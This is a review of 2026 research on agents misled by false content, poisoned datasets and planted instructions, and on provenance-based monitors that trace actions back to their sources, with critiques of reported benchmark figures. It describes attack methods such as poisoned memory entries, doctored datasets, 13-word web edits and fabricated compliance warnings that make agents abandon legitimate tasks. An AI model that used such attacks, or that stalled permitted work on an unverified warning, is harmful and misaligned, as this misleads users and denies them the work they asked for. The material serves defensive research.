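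*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) gave its name to attacks that use false or misleading information instead of instructions. In one example, a website sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. An agent looking for the cheapest ticket should buy there if the promise is true, but will lose the user's money if it is false, and the agent can't tell which from the wording alone.

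Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested such claims against a filter that screened an agent's memory by wording. The filter caught 83.2% of prompt injections in one test, but it refused none of 360 plain false statements, such as a claim in a conversation that the user had 15 playlists when the real number was 20. The false statements made up only 1.2% of the memory, but they cut the agent's accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

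The memory system also labelled each entry by the channel it came through. Karunanidhi stresses that this label does not indicate whether the entry is true. The system ranked entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trust in their source. At the default weight, trust could overcome a similarity advantage of at most 0.175. The attacker gained an advantage of 0.32 by phrasing the false statements like the question, so the defence had no measurable effect.

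A larger weight restored much of the accuracy by subtracting 0.245 from the score of every untrusted entry. Similarity could add at most 0.45, so the subtraction in effect excluded those entries. When Karunanidhi put the correct answers in untrusted entries, the agent retrieved none of them across 120 questions, and its accuracy fell to 4.2%.

Strict admission rules also handle new information poorly. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a filter that admits only registered documents to a collection of building rules. The filter can't tell a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, and new amendments are what users of such a collection most need.

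### Checking claims against other evidence

Schlichtkrull proposes that agents check facts much as journalists do, in five steps.

1. Choose which claims to check, with priority for those that could do the most harm.
2. Look for evidence elsewhere, including published fact-checks, because misleading claims often recur.
3. Assess how reliable the sources are.
4. Decide whether to believe the claim, with a set procedure for missing or conflicting evidence.
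5. Explain the decision to the user.

The third step starts with provenance, because an agent can't assess a source it can't identify. To test the idea, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios in which a research agent had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary. Some agents also received a sentence refuting the document, a critical assessment of its source, or both.

| Model | No help | Refutation | Source assessment | Both |
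|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 88% | 39% | 15% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The figures are the share of misleading documents that the agent passed on. For all 19 models, the assessment of the source helped more than the refutation. But this assessment contained much more than a provenance record does. Schlichtkrull prepared it in advance, and it always pointed to the right conclusion. All the documents were attacks, so the test doesn't show how many honest documents the same warnings would lead an agent to reject.

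An agent would have to find such evidence itself. Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated fact-checkers correctly judge only 60% to 65% of real-world claims, and attackers can plant false evidence for them to find. Some claims also need an answer before any evidence exists. Donors, for example, want to give soon after a disaster, when there may be little reliable reporting to check, and fake charities fooled the undefended models almost every time.

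Knowing the right answer doesn't reliably protect an agent from accepting a wrong one. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that agents adopted corrupted search results in 68.0% of cases. Even on questions they answered correctly without the tool, they adopted the wrong result 56.4% of the time. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models may act on information they explicitly distrust, and that making a claim less credible to a model doesn't necessarily prevent a harmful action. A warning about a claim's source is therefore safer when software also restricts what the agent may do with the claim.

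### Poisoned data in research agents

Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested false evidence on agents that do scientific research. They copied real datasets, altered the copies to support false conclusions, and posted them on data-sharing sites with misleading descriptions. For example, one real dataset of hiring-discrimination studies ended in 2021, so they added invented studies dated to later years. The files didn't contain planted instructions, and the researchers kept them private so that only the test agents could find them.

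The researchers tested three agents on five topics: Claude Code running Opus 4.7, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI running Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 49.56% of 450 runs, the final report included the false findings without any caveat. The rate was 31.3% for Codex, 55.3% for Claude Code and 62.0% for Gemini CLI. The agents flagged a problem with the data in only 6.0% of all runs.

An action-level monitor would have found little to flag, because the user asked for research and the agents searched for data, analysed it and wrote reports. The agents also made mistakes about provenance that a record could have exposed. One described the poisoned dataset as a pre-registered study. Another reported that a published paper cited it, when the paper cited the original dataset. Some agents used the false description to question the methods behind the genuine data.

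Prompts that asked for a more critical analysis reduced the attack's success, but mainly because the agents retrieved the poisoned file less often. The agents didn't become reliably better at recognising it.

Gyevnár and colleagues then tried two defences in another 450 runs, which included a new baseline. A system prompt describing a rigorous, sceptical scientist still left false conclusions without caveats in 16.67% of runs. A provenance audit added five checks:

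- whether credible papers use the dataset
- how many downloads, stars or citations it has
- whether simple statistics reveal anomalies
- whether it agrees with related datasets
- whether someone may have manipulated it on purpose

With the audit, no run produced a false conclusion without caveats, although 8.67% still included some false findings. The agents flagged the poisoning in 77.33% of runs. In three cases, the audit wrongly advised against a genuine dataset.

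Most of this success seems to have come from examining the data. Disagreement with related datasets was by far the best predictor of a high-risk rating, followed by statistical anomalies. Papers and popularity were weaker signals, and Gyevnár and colleagues point out that an attacker can easily inflate download counts. Their audit therefore goes well beyond recording provenance. A provenance record can identify the file an agent used, but the agent needs other data to discover that the file is wrong.

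An attacker may be able to use an existing web page instead of a new file. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, added as few as 13 words to a page that research agents often retrieve. Depending on the topic, the agents cited the added text in 38% to 51% of their reports. As with Flowsh's labels, a record of the web address alone wouldn't distinguish those words from the rest of the page.

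### Harm without a harmful action

Blocking bad actions doesn't undo the belief behind them, so the agent may keep trying. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) describes an experiment that gave simulated agents the same false testimony under different levels of trust. Checks on actions kept the falsehood out of the simulation's accepted history. But agents that accepted the testimony stayed wrong for the whole simulated week, with averages of 838 to 993 actions per run based on the false premise. Only a check on whether to accept the testimony prevented this.

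A false belief can also stop an agent from acting. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) added fabricated warnings, such as an urgent compliance hold, to documents and other material that agents read. The study tested 51 tasks with and without the warning. Depending on the model, 9.8% to 27.5% of the tasks succeeded without the warning but failed with it. When the agents were also instructed to put caution first, this rose to between 41.2% and 86.3%.

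Xiao then labelled each source with a trust level and told the agents to check any warning against official records before stopping. The table shows how many of 15 document tasks the agents completed despite a false warning.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Caution first | Source labels and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |

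Xiao tested how much depended on the labels by forging them while leaving the official records intact. The share of tasks in which the agent held back stayed at 0% for DeepSeek, fell from 27% to 20% for GPT-5.4 and rose from 0% to 7% for Gemini. In these tasks, checking the records evidently protected the agents more than the labels did. In a separate set of 16 publishing tasks, forged labels raised Gemini's rate from 25% to 38%, a difference of two tasks.

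## Tracing an action back to its sources

An overseer can also work backwards from an action, either while a tool call waits for approval or after something has gone wrong. The overseer needs to determine whether an untrusted source influenced the action and whether any legitimate evidence supports it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* treats these as separate questions because a tool result can change an agent's decision without justifying it. Each question can be answered yes or no, so there are four possible combinations.

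| | Legitimate evidence supports the action | No legitimate evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| An untrusted source influenced it | The agent reads on a web page that the supplier is bankrupt, confirms it in a court notice and cancels the order | The agent cancels the order because of the web page alone |
| No untrusted source influenced it | The agent emails the boss at the address in the company address book | The agent invents a job number and deletes that job |

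A search for untrusted influence flags both cancellations, while a search for supporting evidence flags only the unsound one. The search for evidence also catches the invented job number, which the search for influence misses.

An ordinary log doesn't show whether a source influenced an action or whether it supports the action. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, establishing influence requires information-flow tracking or an experiment, such as replaying the run with some of the material removed. A person or a model judges support by comparing texts. Agents can also declare their own sources, for example by citing a page, but these are the weakest records because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

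### NeuroTaint's graph of influences

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which searches the log of a finished run for untrusted influence. The log contains tool calls and their results, memory operations and the model's written reasoning. A settings file lists which tools are sources, meaning their output may contain an attacker's text, and which are sinks, meaning their use has consequences.

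NeuroTaint looks for three kinds of influence:

- Text from a source ends up in a sink's arguments, perhaps in different words. In one example, a web page tells a research agent to put a confidential patient note in its memo but to rewrite it in polished language.
- A source changes which tool the agent uses, or whether it uses one at all. In another example, a poisoned search result leads an agent to send its findings to an outside address instead of running some code.
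- The influence passes through memory. An agent saves a confidential financial forecast in one session and writes it into a report days later.

The second example is less clear-cut than Cai and colleagues suggest, because the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the tool call. A better example would be a file that leads the agent to delete a folder the user had named, since the call would contain none of the file's text.

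NeuroTaint builds a graph in which each point is a tool call, with its arguments, labels and session. Each link carries the label of the original source and a confidence score. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels beside the text and restores them when the agent retrieves it. A note that came from a web page therefore stays linked to that page even if it reads like the user's own habit, which makes it harder to disguise untrusted content by passing it through memory.

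NeuroTaint doesn't raise an alarm when the agent reads or retrieves untrusted text. When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint checks every source with a path to that call for evidence that the source influenced it.

### Matching the text

NeuroTaint first compares the source's text with the sink's arguments, in four stages that run from the most exact to the most general.

1. **A planted marker.** The software adds a unique random code to the text that a source returns. If the code appears in the sink's arguments, the agent copied from that source. This stage has to act while the agent is running, and it fails if the software can't alter the incoming text or the agent leaves the code out.
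2. **Shared wording.** The software finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the two texts, which is the longest sequence that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps.
3. **Shared meaning.** A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the software measures how similar the lists are. This can catch a paraphrase that shares few words with the original.
4. **Matching by passage.** The software splits the source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the arguments. One planted paragraph in a long financial report would barely affect a comparison with the whole report.

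The score for shared wording is

σ(*a*, *b*) = |LCS(*a*, *b*)| / min(|*a*|, |*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of text *a*. Suppose a tool argument has 12 words, and 6 of them appear in the same order in a long web page. Counted in words, the score is 6/12, or 0.5. NeuroTaint treats 0.15 or more as a match. Cai and colleagues chose a low threshold because tool arguments tend to be short, but at that level two common words out of 12 would be enough.

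### Testing what would have happened otherwise

If text matching finds nothing, NeuroTaint runs a counterfactual test. It replaces the source's text in the history with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and leaves the rest unchanged. It then prompts a language model with both versions to predict whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments. If the prediction is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

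Let Π be the real run and Π′ the run with the neutral text. By the paper's definition, the source influenced call *j* if

*tool<sub>j</sub>* ∉ Π′ or *args<sub>j</sub>*(Π′) ≠ *args<sub>j</sub>*(Π)

In other words, the call either disappears or changes. But NeuroTaint never produces Π′. Its judging model predicts what the agent would have done, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate. ExpGuard ran each task twice to label its training data, which takes more computation but shows the difference directly.

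The test also neutralises one source at a time, so, like other tests of this kind, it can miss two pages that carry the same instruction. Cai and colleagues account for cases where two sources are both needed to cause an action, but not for cases where either one is enough.

Other systems from 2026 measure influence on the acting model itself, before the tool runs. *ActGuard* (2026) compares the tool the agent has proposed with the most plausible of the tools that the task was expected to need. Let *m*(*C*) be the log-probability the model gives the proposed tool in context *C*, minus the log-probability it gives the expected one. The influence of a passage *s* is then

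*A*(*s*) = *m*(*C*) − *m*(*C* without *s*)

A large positive score means the passage made the model more likely to choose the unexpected tool. ActGuard merges near-duplicate passages first, which helps when two pages carry the same instruction. *CausalArmor* (2026) focuses on privileged actions, such as sending or writing, and treats each untrusted tool result as one unit.

### NeuroTaint's results on TaintBench

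Cai and colleagues knew of no test suite that recorded whether a source had influenced a sink, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. An untrusted source is supposed to influence the sink in half of the scenarios but not in the others. They ran each scenario five times and counted an alarm if the detector raised one in at least three runs.

They report results as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall (*R*) is the share of real cases that the detector finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

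F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 score is high only if both precision and recall are high. NeuroTaint raised 203 alarms, of which 187 were correct, so its precision was 187/203, or 0.921. Its recall was 187/200, or 0.935, and its F1 score was 0.928. A baseline that Cai and colleagues call Fides had an F1 score of 0.522.

The baseline's F1 score is suspiciously low. A detector that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would score 0.667, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The breakdown by scenario type shows where the baseline went wrong.

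| Type of scenario | Scenarios | Correct result | NeuroTaint alarms | "Fides" alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source changes the agent's choice of action | 40 | alarm | 37 | 17 |
| Influence passes between sessions or agents | 30 | alarm | 28 | 5 |
| Other kinds of influence | 130 | alarm | 122 | 86 |
| Source and sink both present, no influence | 140 | no alarm | 1 | 94 |
| Untrusted text on the same topic as the output | 14 | no alarm | 14 | 9 |
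| The model could have written the output from general knowledge | 6 | no alarm | 1 | 3 |
| Clean runs | 40 | no alarm | 0 | 0 |

The baseline looks for a known path from a source tool to a sink tool. The system that Costa and colleagues published is much more cautious. In its basic loop, the untrusted label spreads to every later choice of tool and to any data that tools save, so it should flag nearly all of the first 70 scenarios in the table. The baseline flagged 22. The baseline also raised no alarms with four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that it was connected to them incorrectly.

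A faithful copy of the basic loop would probably catch almost every real case and raise false alarms on most of the rest. Its F1 score would then be between 0.67 and 0.71, depending on whether it also flagged the clean runs. NeuroTaint would still do better, by raising fewer false alarms, not by finding more attacks. It addresses label creep but misses 13 cases.

NeuroTaint's own score should also be discounted somewhat, because the same team designed the detector and the scenarios, and the scenarios cover the three kinds of influence the detector looks for. Two of the authors reviewed all the scenarios and fixed the labels before comparing the systems. This prevents later adjustment but doesn't make the suite independent.

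The labels also describe what should happen in a scenario, not what happened in a particular run. When the agent was switched from GPT-4.1-mini, used in the main test, to Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547, probably in large part because the stronger model ignored many of the planted instructions. The benchmark counts each of those runs as a miss, although there may have been no influence to find. It also counts an alarm as correct even if the source had no effect in that run.

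One setting may have inflated the measured precision. The usual threshold for shared meaning is 0.60, but Cai and colleagues used 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If the harmless scenarios ran under those policies, the detector was harder to trigger in the scenarios where any alarm would have been false.

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios involving same-topic text, and these errors would matter in everyday use. It would probably also wrongly flag an agent that writes a report from trusted documents after reading an untrusted page on the same subject.

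Cai and colleagues also passed the 203 alarms to a second model, which decided whether to block each action as unsafe. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, the combination blocked 179 of the 200 real cases and none of the others. With GPT-4.1-mini, it blocked only 126. Cai and colleagues don't report how well the same reviewers would have done on all 400 runs without NeuroTaint's evidence, so the test doesn't show how much an action-level monitor gains from provenance.

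### Finding the passage that guided the agent

If an alarm points to a long web page, the overseer still has to find the relevant sentence. *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AttnLocate, which, like Sightline, uses the model's attention. It looks for the exact passage that the model treated as an instruction, and it works in three steps.

1. For the words of the proposed tool call, the software measures how much attention the model paid to each earlier token. It averages over the parallel attention units in each layer and gives the most weight to layers about two-thirds of the way through the model.
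2. A small neural network, adapted from software that finds objects in images, marks where the guiding passage starts and ends, or reports that there isn't one.
3. Ordinary software looks up who supplied the passage. If that provider has less authority than the call requires, the software treats the call as unauthorised.

Text that looks like an instruction shouldn't trigger an alarm if the model ignored it. The design also separates influence from permission, so a developer can change which providers may give instructions without retraining the network.

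Gao and colleagues tested AttnLocate on instructions planted in tool descriptions and in tool results. They measured accuracy as the text shared by the predicted and true passages divided by all the text in either one, and the average was 0.743. AttnLocate caught 93.4% of the unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the others. On Qwen3-8B, it caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 5.6%, compared with 90.0% and 12.9% for TracLLM, which removes passages and measures the effect.

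AttnLocate became less accurate as the context grew, catching 97.2% of unauthorised calls when the context had at most 256 tokens but 85.7% when it had more than 2,048. A long agent run can far exceed that length. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses someone else's model through an online service can't apply it. In the main tests, Gao and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of model and test suite. A detector trained on one model still worked on others, but less well.

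All the attacks were planted instructions, so the tests provide no evidence that AttnLocate would trace the agent's decision to a false statement of fact, such as the report of the supplier's bankruptcy.

### Checking that evidence supports the action

A source can influence an action without making it wrong. If a user asks an agent to pay the amount on a bill, the bill has to influence the payment. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) warns that causal signals can make legitimate tool use look like an attack.

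*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes ProvenanceGuard, a system that instead looks for evidence supporting each tool call that would change something. It allows the call only if the available context (the user's request, the tools' documentation, and the history of earlier calls and results) justifies it.

ProvenanceGuard, a system by She and colleagues, is designed to catch cases where an agent has misunderstood the user or made an unjustified assumption, which they call "misalignment". Attacks and malicious agents are outside its scope. The system applies three tests in order and blocks the call at the first failure.

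1. **Tool.** A language model checks whether the tool's documented purpose fits the step that the agent is carrying out. This test is meant to catch an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user asked it to request $30 from him.
2. **Parameters.** The model looks for evidence behind each factual value in the call. If the user asked for $30 and the call says $300, the test fails.
3. **Interpretation.** The model checks whether the context justifies more than one action. If the user says only to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it or decline it, so it should ask. The software doesn't show the model the proposed call at this stage, because the model might look for reasons to agree with it.

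The central condition in the parameter test is

∀(*p*, *v*) ∃*e* ∈ *E*(*q*, *h*) : DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*)

Every parameter's value must follow from a piece of evidence in the request or the history. The evidence doesn't have to contain the value. For example, $1,700 follows from a statement that the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. The test doesn't apply to text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email.

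This test addresses a gap in Anthropic's monitor because ProvenanceGuard can look for an identifier such as "job abc123" in earlier tool results. But ProvenanceGuard's model has to read those results, including any hostile text in them.

The tool test is weaker in practice than its definition. The definition requires the agent's current step to contribute to the user's request, but the working system takes that step from the agent's own plan without checking it. If the agent had already planned to send Daniel money, the payment tool would fit the plan and pass, and one of the later tests would have to catch the mistake. She and her colleagues acknowledge that a faulty plan can make a wrong action look justified.

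### ProvenanceGuard's results

She and her colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a model that received definitions of the three kinds of mistake and judged each action directly. They also tested asking the model to consider provenance in a single prompt, without dividing the work into stages. The figures below are averages over 11 models.

| Measure | Plain model judge | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
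|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Most of the reduction in missed mistakes comes from asking about provenance, since the single prompt achieves much of it. Dividing the work into stages matters more for reducing interruptions. On WorkBench, the single prompt interrupted successful runs more often than the plain judge, while ProvenanceGuard interrupted fewer than half as many.

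The dramatic result on Agent-SafetyBench comes from a narrow set of runs, chosen because the agent had used a tool without enough information. Most of the mistakes were therefore the kind that the interpretation test targets. On WorkBench, which has a broader mix of cases, the system missed nearly one misaligned run in five.

ProvenanceGuard also helped stronger models less, reducing needless questions but not improving detection. With GPT-5 on WorkBench, it missed 7.4% of misaligned runs, while the plain judge missed 2.3%. The plain judge missed fewer partly because it interrupted runs more often, including 45.2% of the successful ones, compared with 13.2% for ProvenanceGuard.

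The increase in interruptions on Agent-SafetyBench wasn't statistically significant, but 34 aligned runs are too few to rule out a real increase. An agent that matched WorkBench's expected actions wasn't necessarily right to proceed, because the user's request may have been unclear. Some of the interruptions on WorkBench may therefore have been reasonable.

ProvenanceGuard infers all its provenance. It uses a model to match each value to the evidence that supports it, and in the tests GPT-5 also had to reconstruct the agents' plans because neither suite included them.

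The parameter test accepts any earlier tool result as evidence, whoever wrote it. If a web page contains a forged address-book entry for the user's boss, the model can trace the recipient to that page and approve the call. A page that falsely reports the supplier's bankruptcy would also count as evidence for cancelling the order. ProvenanceGuard can therefore catch a value that has no source, but not one from an untrustworthy source. A designer could add trust levels like those in PACT, so that a recipient would need evidence from the user or the real address book. She et al. did not test this combination.

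### Recording each change of belief

NeuroTaint and ProvenanceGuard reconstruct the reasons for an action once the agent has proposed or taken it. Li and colleagues, who proposed auditable belief updates, want the software to record those reasons as the agent's beliefs change. Their design, the Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS), stores every belief with five pieces of information:

- how strongly the agent holds it
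- how uncertain it is
- the evidence behind it
- how reliable the source is
- how vulnerable it is to manipulation

New information goes through three steps before it can change a belief. First, a language model extracts the claim, the passages that support it and the proposed change. Next, the software checks identifiers, senders, timestamps, signatures and the origin of any memories involved, and traces each source back to its root. Finally, the software accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it, and records the decision with the evidence.

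The part that limits or rejects changes is called the Cognitive Firewall. It looks for a mismatch between strong pressure and weak evidence. Let *e* be the strength of the verified evidence and *s* the reliability of the source. The quality of the evidence is

*q* = α*e* + β*s*

where α and β add up to 1 and α is the larger. The mismatch is

*m* = (1 − *q*) × max(*r*<sub>int</sub>, *r*<sub>coord</sub>)

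Here *r*<sub>int</sub> measures pressure in the message, such as urgency, appeals to authority or unsupported repetition, and *r*<sub>coord</sub> measures signs that several sources are acting together.

Suppose that α is 0.7 and β is 0.3, and that an unknown sender offers little evidence, with *e* at 0.2 and *s* at 0.3. Then *q* is 0.23. If the message is very pushy, with a pressure score of 0.9, the mismatch is about 0.69. If the same sender calmly but falsely states that the supplier has gone bankrupt, with a pressure score of 0.1, the mismatch is about 0.08. This part of the firewall is therefore better at detecting manipulation than plain falsehood.

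A separate rule covers calm claims. The software won't accept any change whose evidence it can't trace or whose overall quality *Q* is below a minimum. It also limits how far a belief can move in one step:

*B* = η*Q*(1 − *u*)(1 − *r*<sub>int</sub>)

where η sets the scale and *u* is the agent's uncertainty about the claim. The bankruptcy report would have a low *Q* if it came from a single unknown page, so it could change the belief only slightly, if at all. The formula has an odd consequence, however. The limit shrinks as uncertainty grows, so the same good evidence can move an undecided agent less than a confident one. Normally, an undecided agent should be easier to persuade with good evidence.

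EB-MAS checks an agent's beliefs rather than its actions, so it could catch a false claim that persuades the agent to do nothing. PIPES has the same advantage over action review. The records also carry a risk. Li and colleagues warn that a system that estimates how easily a user's beliefs can shift could invade that user's mental privacy.

### False agreement among agents

Agents that work together can mistake repetition for confirmation. Li and colleagues describe an online auction in which a seller controls several agents that keep bidding and commenting. A buyer takes them for independent participants and concludes that the item must be valuable, although no new evidence about it has appeared.

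EB-MAS traces sources to their roots and treats those that share a root as depending on the same evidence, so ten websites that repeat one press release don't count as ten confirmations. It also multiplies the influence of the group's opinion by a number between 0 and 1. This number falls if the sources depend on one another, the evidence is weak, the participants seem to be coordinating, or the agreement is confined to one cluster of agents.

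The software also keeps a history of changes to each belief and compares the total change with the total evidence. Otherwise, an attacker could change a belief substantially through many small steps that each look acceptable.

Li and colleagues have tested these ideas only in simulations and small prototypes. The simulations use assumed random processes, so they illustrate the design more than they test it. In a prototype test with 400 attacks through tools and memory, EB-MAS stopped every attack and allowed every normal tool choice, but so did a simple list of trusted tools.

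In a harder test, a GPT-4o-mini agent received four rounds of messages. The attacks included repeated persuasion from one source, several sources that shared one origin, and a trusted source whose claims gradually drifted. The harmless cases matched the attacks in number of apparent sources, apparent evidence and stated reliability.

| Method | Unsafe changes accepted, out of 240 | Sound changes blocked, out of 219 |
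|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified root sources | 24 | 0 |
| Trained provenance classifier | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without the checks on shared roots and total change | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

Without the checks on shared roots and total change, EB-MAS did no better than the agent alone. The evidence scores could not distinguish attacks from harmless cases because the two had matching scores. All 20 of the classifier's failures involved the trusted source that drifted, and a record of the source's identity alone can't reveal that drift.

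This is reasonable evidence that tracing claims to a common root can reveal false agreement when the records are accurate. But Li and colleagues designed the attacks to target the weaknesses that the two checks address. They also removed both checks together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. They leave forged provenance, corrupted source registries, and more realistic settings such as AgentDojo for later tests.

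## What origin tracking costs in capability

An agent that tracks where its information came from usually completes fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, or needs more help to complete the same ones. The losses have four causes:

- The design can't express the task. CaMeL's planning model writes its whole plan before the agent reads anything, so it can't handle "deal with whatever this email asks for".
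- The rules block a safe action. Because of label creep, an agent that has read an unrelated web page may be unable to move a meeting.
- The model makes mistakes because the design is harder to use. For example, it may mix up the names of variables whose contents it can't see.
- The protection takes extra work. Somebody has to pay for more computing, write labels and rules, and answer approval requests.

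A utility score doesn't show why a task failed, and it leaves out the extra work altogether.

### Fides with its rules on and off

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. They compared it with a basic planner, which puts every tool result straight into the context. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings.

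| Agent | GPT-4o, rules off | GPT-4o, rules on | o1, rules off | o1, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner | 84.3% | 41.9% | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| Fides | 60.6% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With the rules off, the software blocks nothing, so the gap between the agents mostly reflects how much harder Fides is to use. With the rules on, label creep stops the basic planner from taking many necessary actions, and its score fell by about 40 points with both models. Fides keeps much of the untrusted text in variables, so it lost only 11 points with GPT-4o and 17 with o1. With the rules on, Fides does worse than an unrestricted basic planner but better than one under the same rules.

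Costa and colleagues report that with o1, Fides's task completion rate was 6.3 percentage points lower than the basic planner's with the rules off. With GPT-4o, it was 23.7 points lower. With the rules on, Fides's rate was higher than the basic planner's by 8 points with GPT-4o (about 19% more tasks) and 16 points with o1 (about 37% more).

Neither comparison measures all the capability lost to protection. Replacing an unrestricted basic planner with Fides and its rules would lower the score from 84.0% to 60.8% with o1, a loss of 23 points, and by 34 points with GPT-4o.

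Costa and colleagues examined the tasks that Fides failed with GPT-4o and found that the rules had blocked most of them as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures came from the model's mistakes. In one Slack task, it listed all the channels even though the user had named the right one, and the list made the context untrusted.

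Some of the successes were luck. Costa and colleagues also tested a planner that could handle variables but not read their contents. By their classification, it should have failed every travel task, but with GPT-4o it scored 43%. It sometimes guessed correctly, for instance recommending the right hotel without seeing any ratings. With o1, it scored 2%.

### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

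An unrestricted agent in a test suite can send money without asking anyone, but many commercial agents ask a person before they do anything consequential. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier comparisons were uneven because researchers compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that, in effect, had unlimited approvals.

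Their alternative is to count approvals. Let *v<sub>i</sub>* be the number of calls in task *i* that need a person's approval, and let *n* be the number of tasks. The completion rate with at most *k* approvals per task is

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks with *v<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *k*) / *n*

Prudentia is a version of Fides whose planning model is given the labels and rules. Before revealing a variable's contents, the model must explain why they are needed and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. The table gives the AgentDojo results with GPT-5.

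| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals in all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic planner with labels, asks only when a call breaks a rule | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| Fides | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Working alone, Prudentia completed about as many tasks as the basic planner did with unlimited approvals. It needed roughly one approval for every 11 completed tasks, compared with the basic planner's three for every four.

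The results also suggest that stronger models make fewer mistakes with variables. With unlimited approvals, Fides's completion rate was 16 percentage points lower than the basic planner's when both used GPT-4o, but 7 points higher when both used GPT-5. Prudentia's extra planning didn't help every model. With GPT-4o and no approvals, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks and Fides completed 50.3%.

On WASP, a set of web-browsing tests, Prudentia needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic planner with all four models. Hiding untrusted text helped because the planted instructions often confused the basic planner. These tasks were easy to protect because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written.

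### PACT's results on AgentDojo

Fan and colleagues ran PACT on AgentDojo with five models, alongside versions of Fides and CaMeL they added to the same test software. Each cell below gives utility first, then the share of 27 attacker goals the agent resisted.

| Model | No defence | Fides | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% / 92.6% | 19.6% / 88.9% | 11.3% / 100% | 18.6% / 100% |
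| Qwen-plus | 60.8% / 88.9% | 59.8% / 85.2% | 29.9% / 100% | 45.4% / 100% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% / 96.3% | 50.5% / 96.3% | 29.9% / 100% | 38.1% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% / 96.3% | 48.5% / 96.3% | 28.9% / 100% | 42.3% / 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% / 88.9% | 55.7% / 88.9% | 30.9% / 100% | 46.4% / 100% |

PACT was consistently more useful than CaMeL. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 45 of the 97 tasks, while CaMeL completed 30. This supports the idea that an agent can do more if the rules treat an email's recipient and body differently.

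The security gain over no defence is much less certain. The undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacker goals, so PACT could stop at most three more per model. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped three more attacks but completed 13 fewer ordinary tasks. With Qwen-max, it stopped one more and completed eight fewer. Stronger attacks might have shown a larger benefit, but these results can't establish that.

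The paper also gives inconsistent security figures for PACT with Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. Both are 100% in the table but 96.3% in the text, or one successful attack for each model. A separate experiment in the paper found 96.3% security and 18.6% utility. PACT had the same utility with Qwen-turbo, so the lower security figure is probably right for that model.

The Fides column looks unreliable as evidence of how much Fides reduces the agent's capability or how well it prevents attacks. With Qwen-plus, the agent resisted fewer attacks with this version of Fides than with no defence, but Costa and colleagues found no successful attacks with Fides's rules on.

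### Tasks that need a new plan

AgentDojo's tasks favor designs that plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Costa and colleagues classified about 20 as data-dependent, a broader category that includes some tasks a program with an if-statement can handle.

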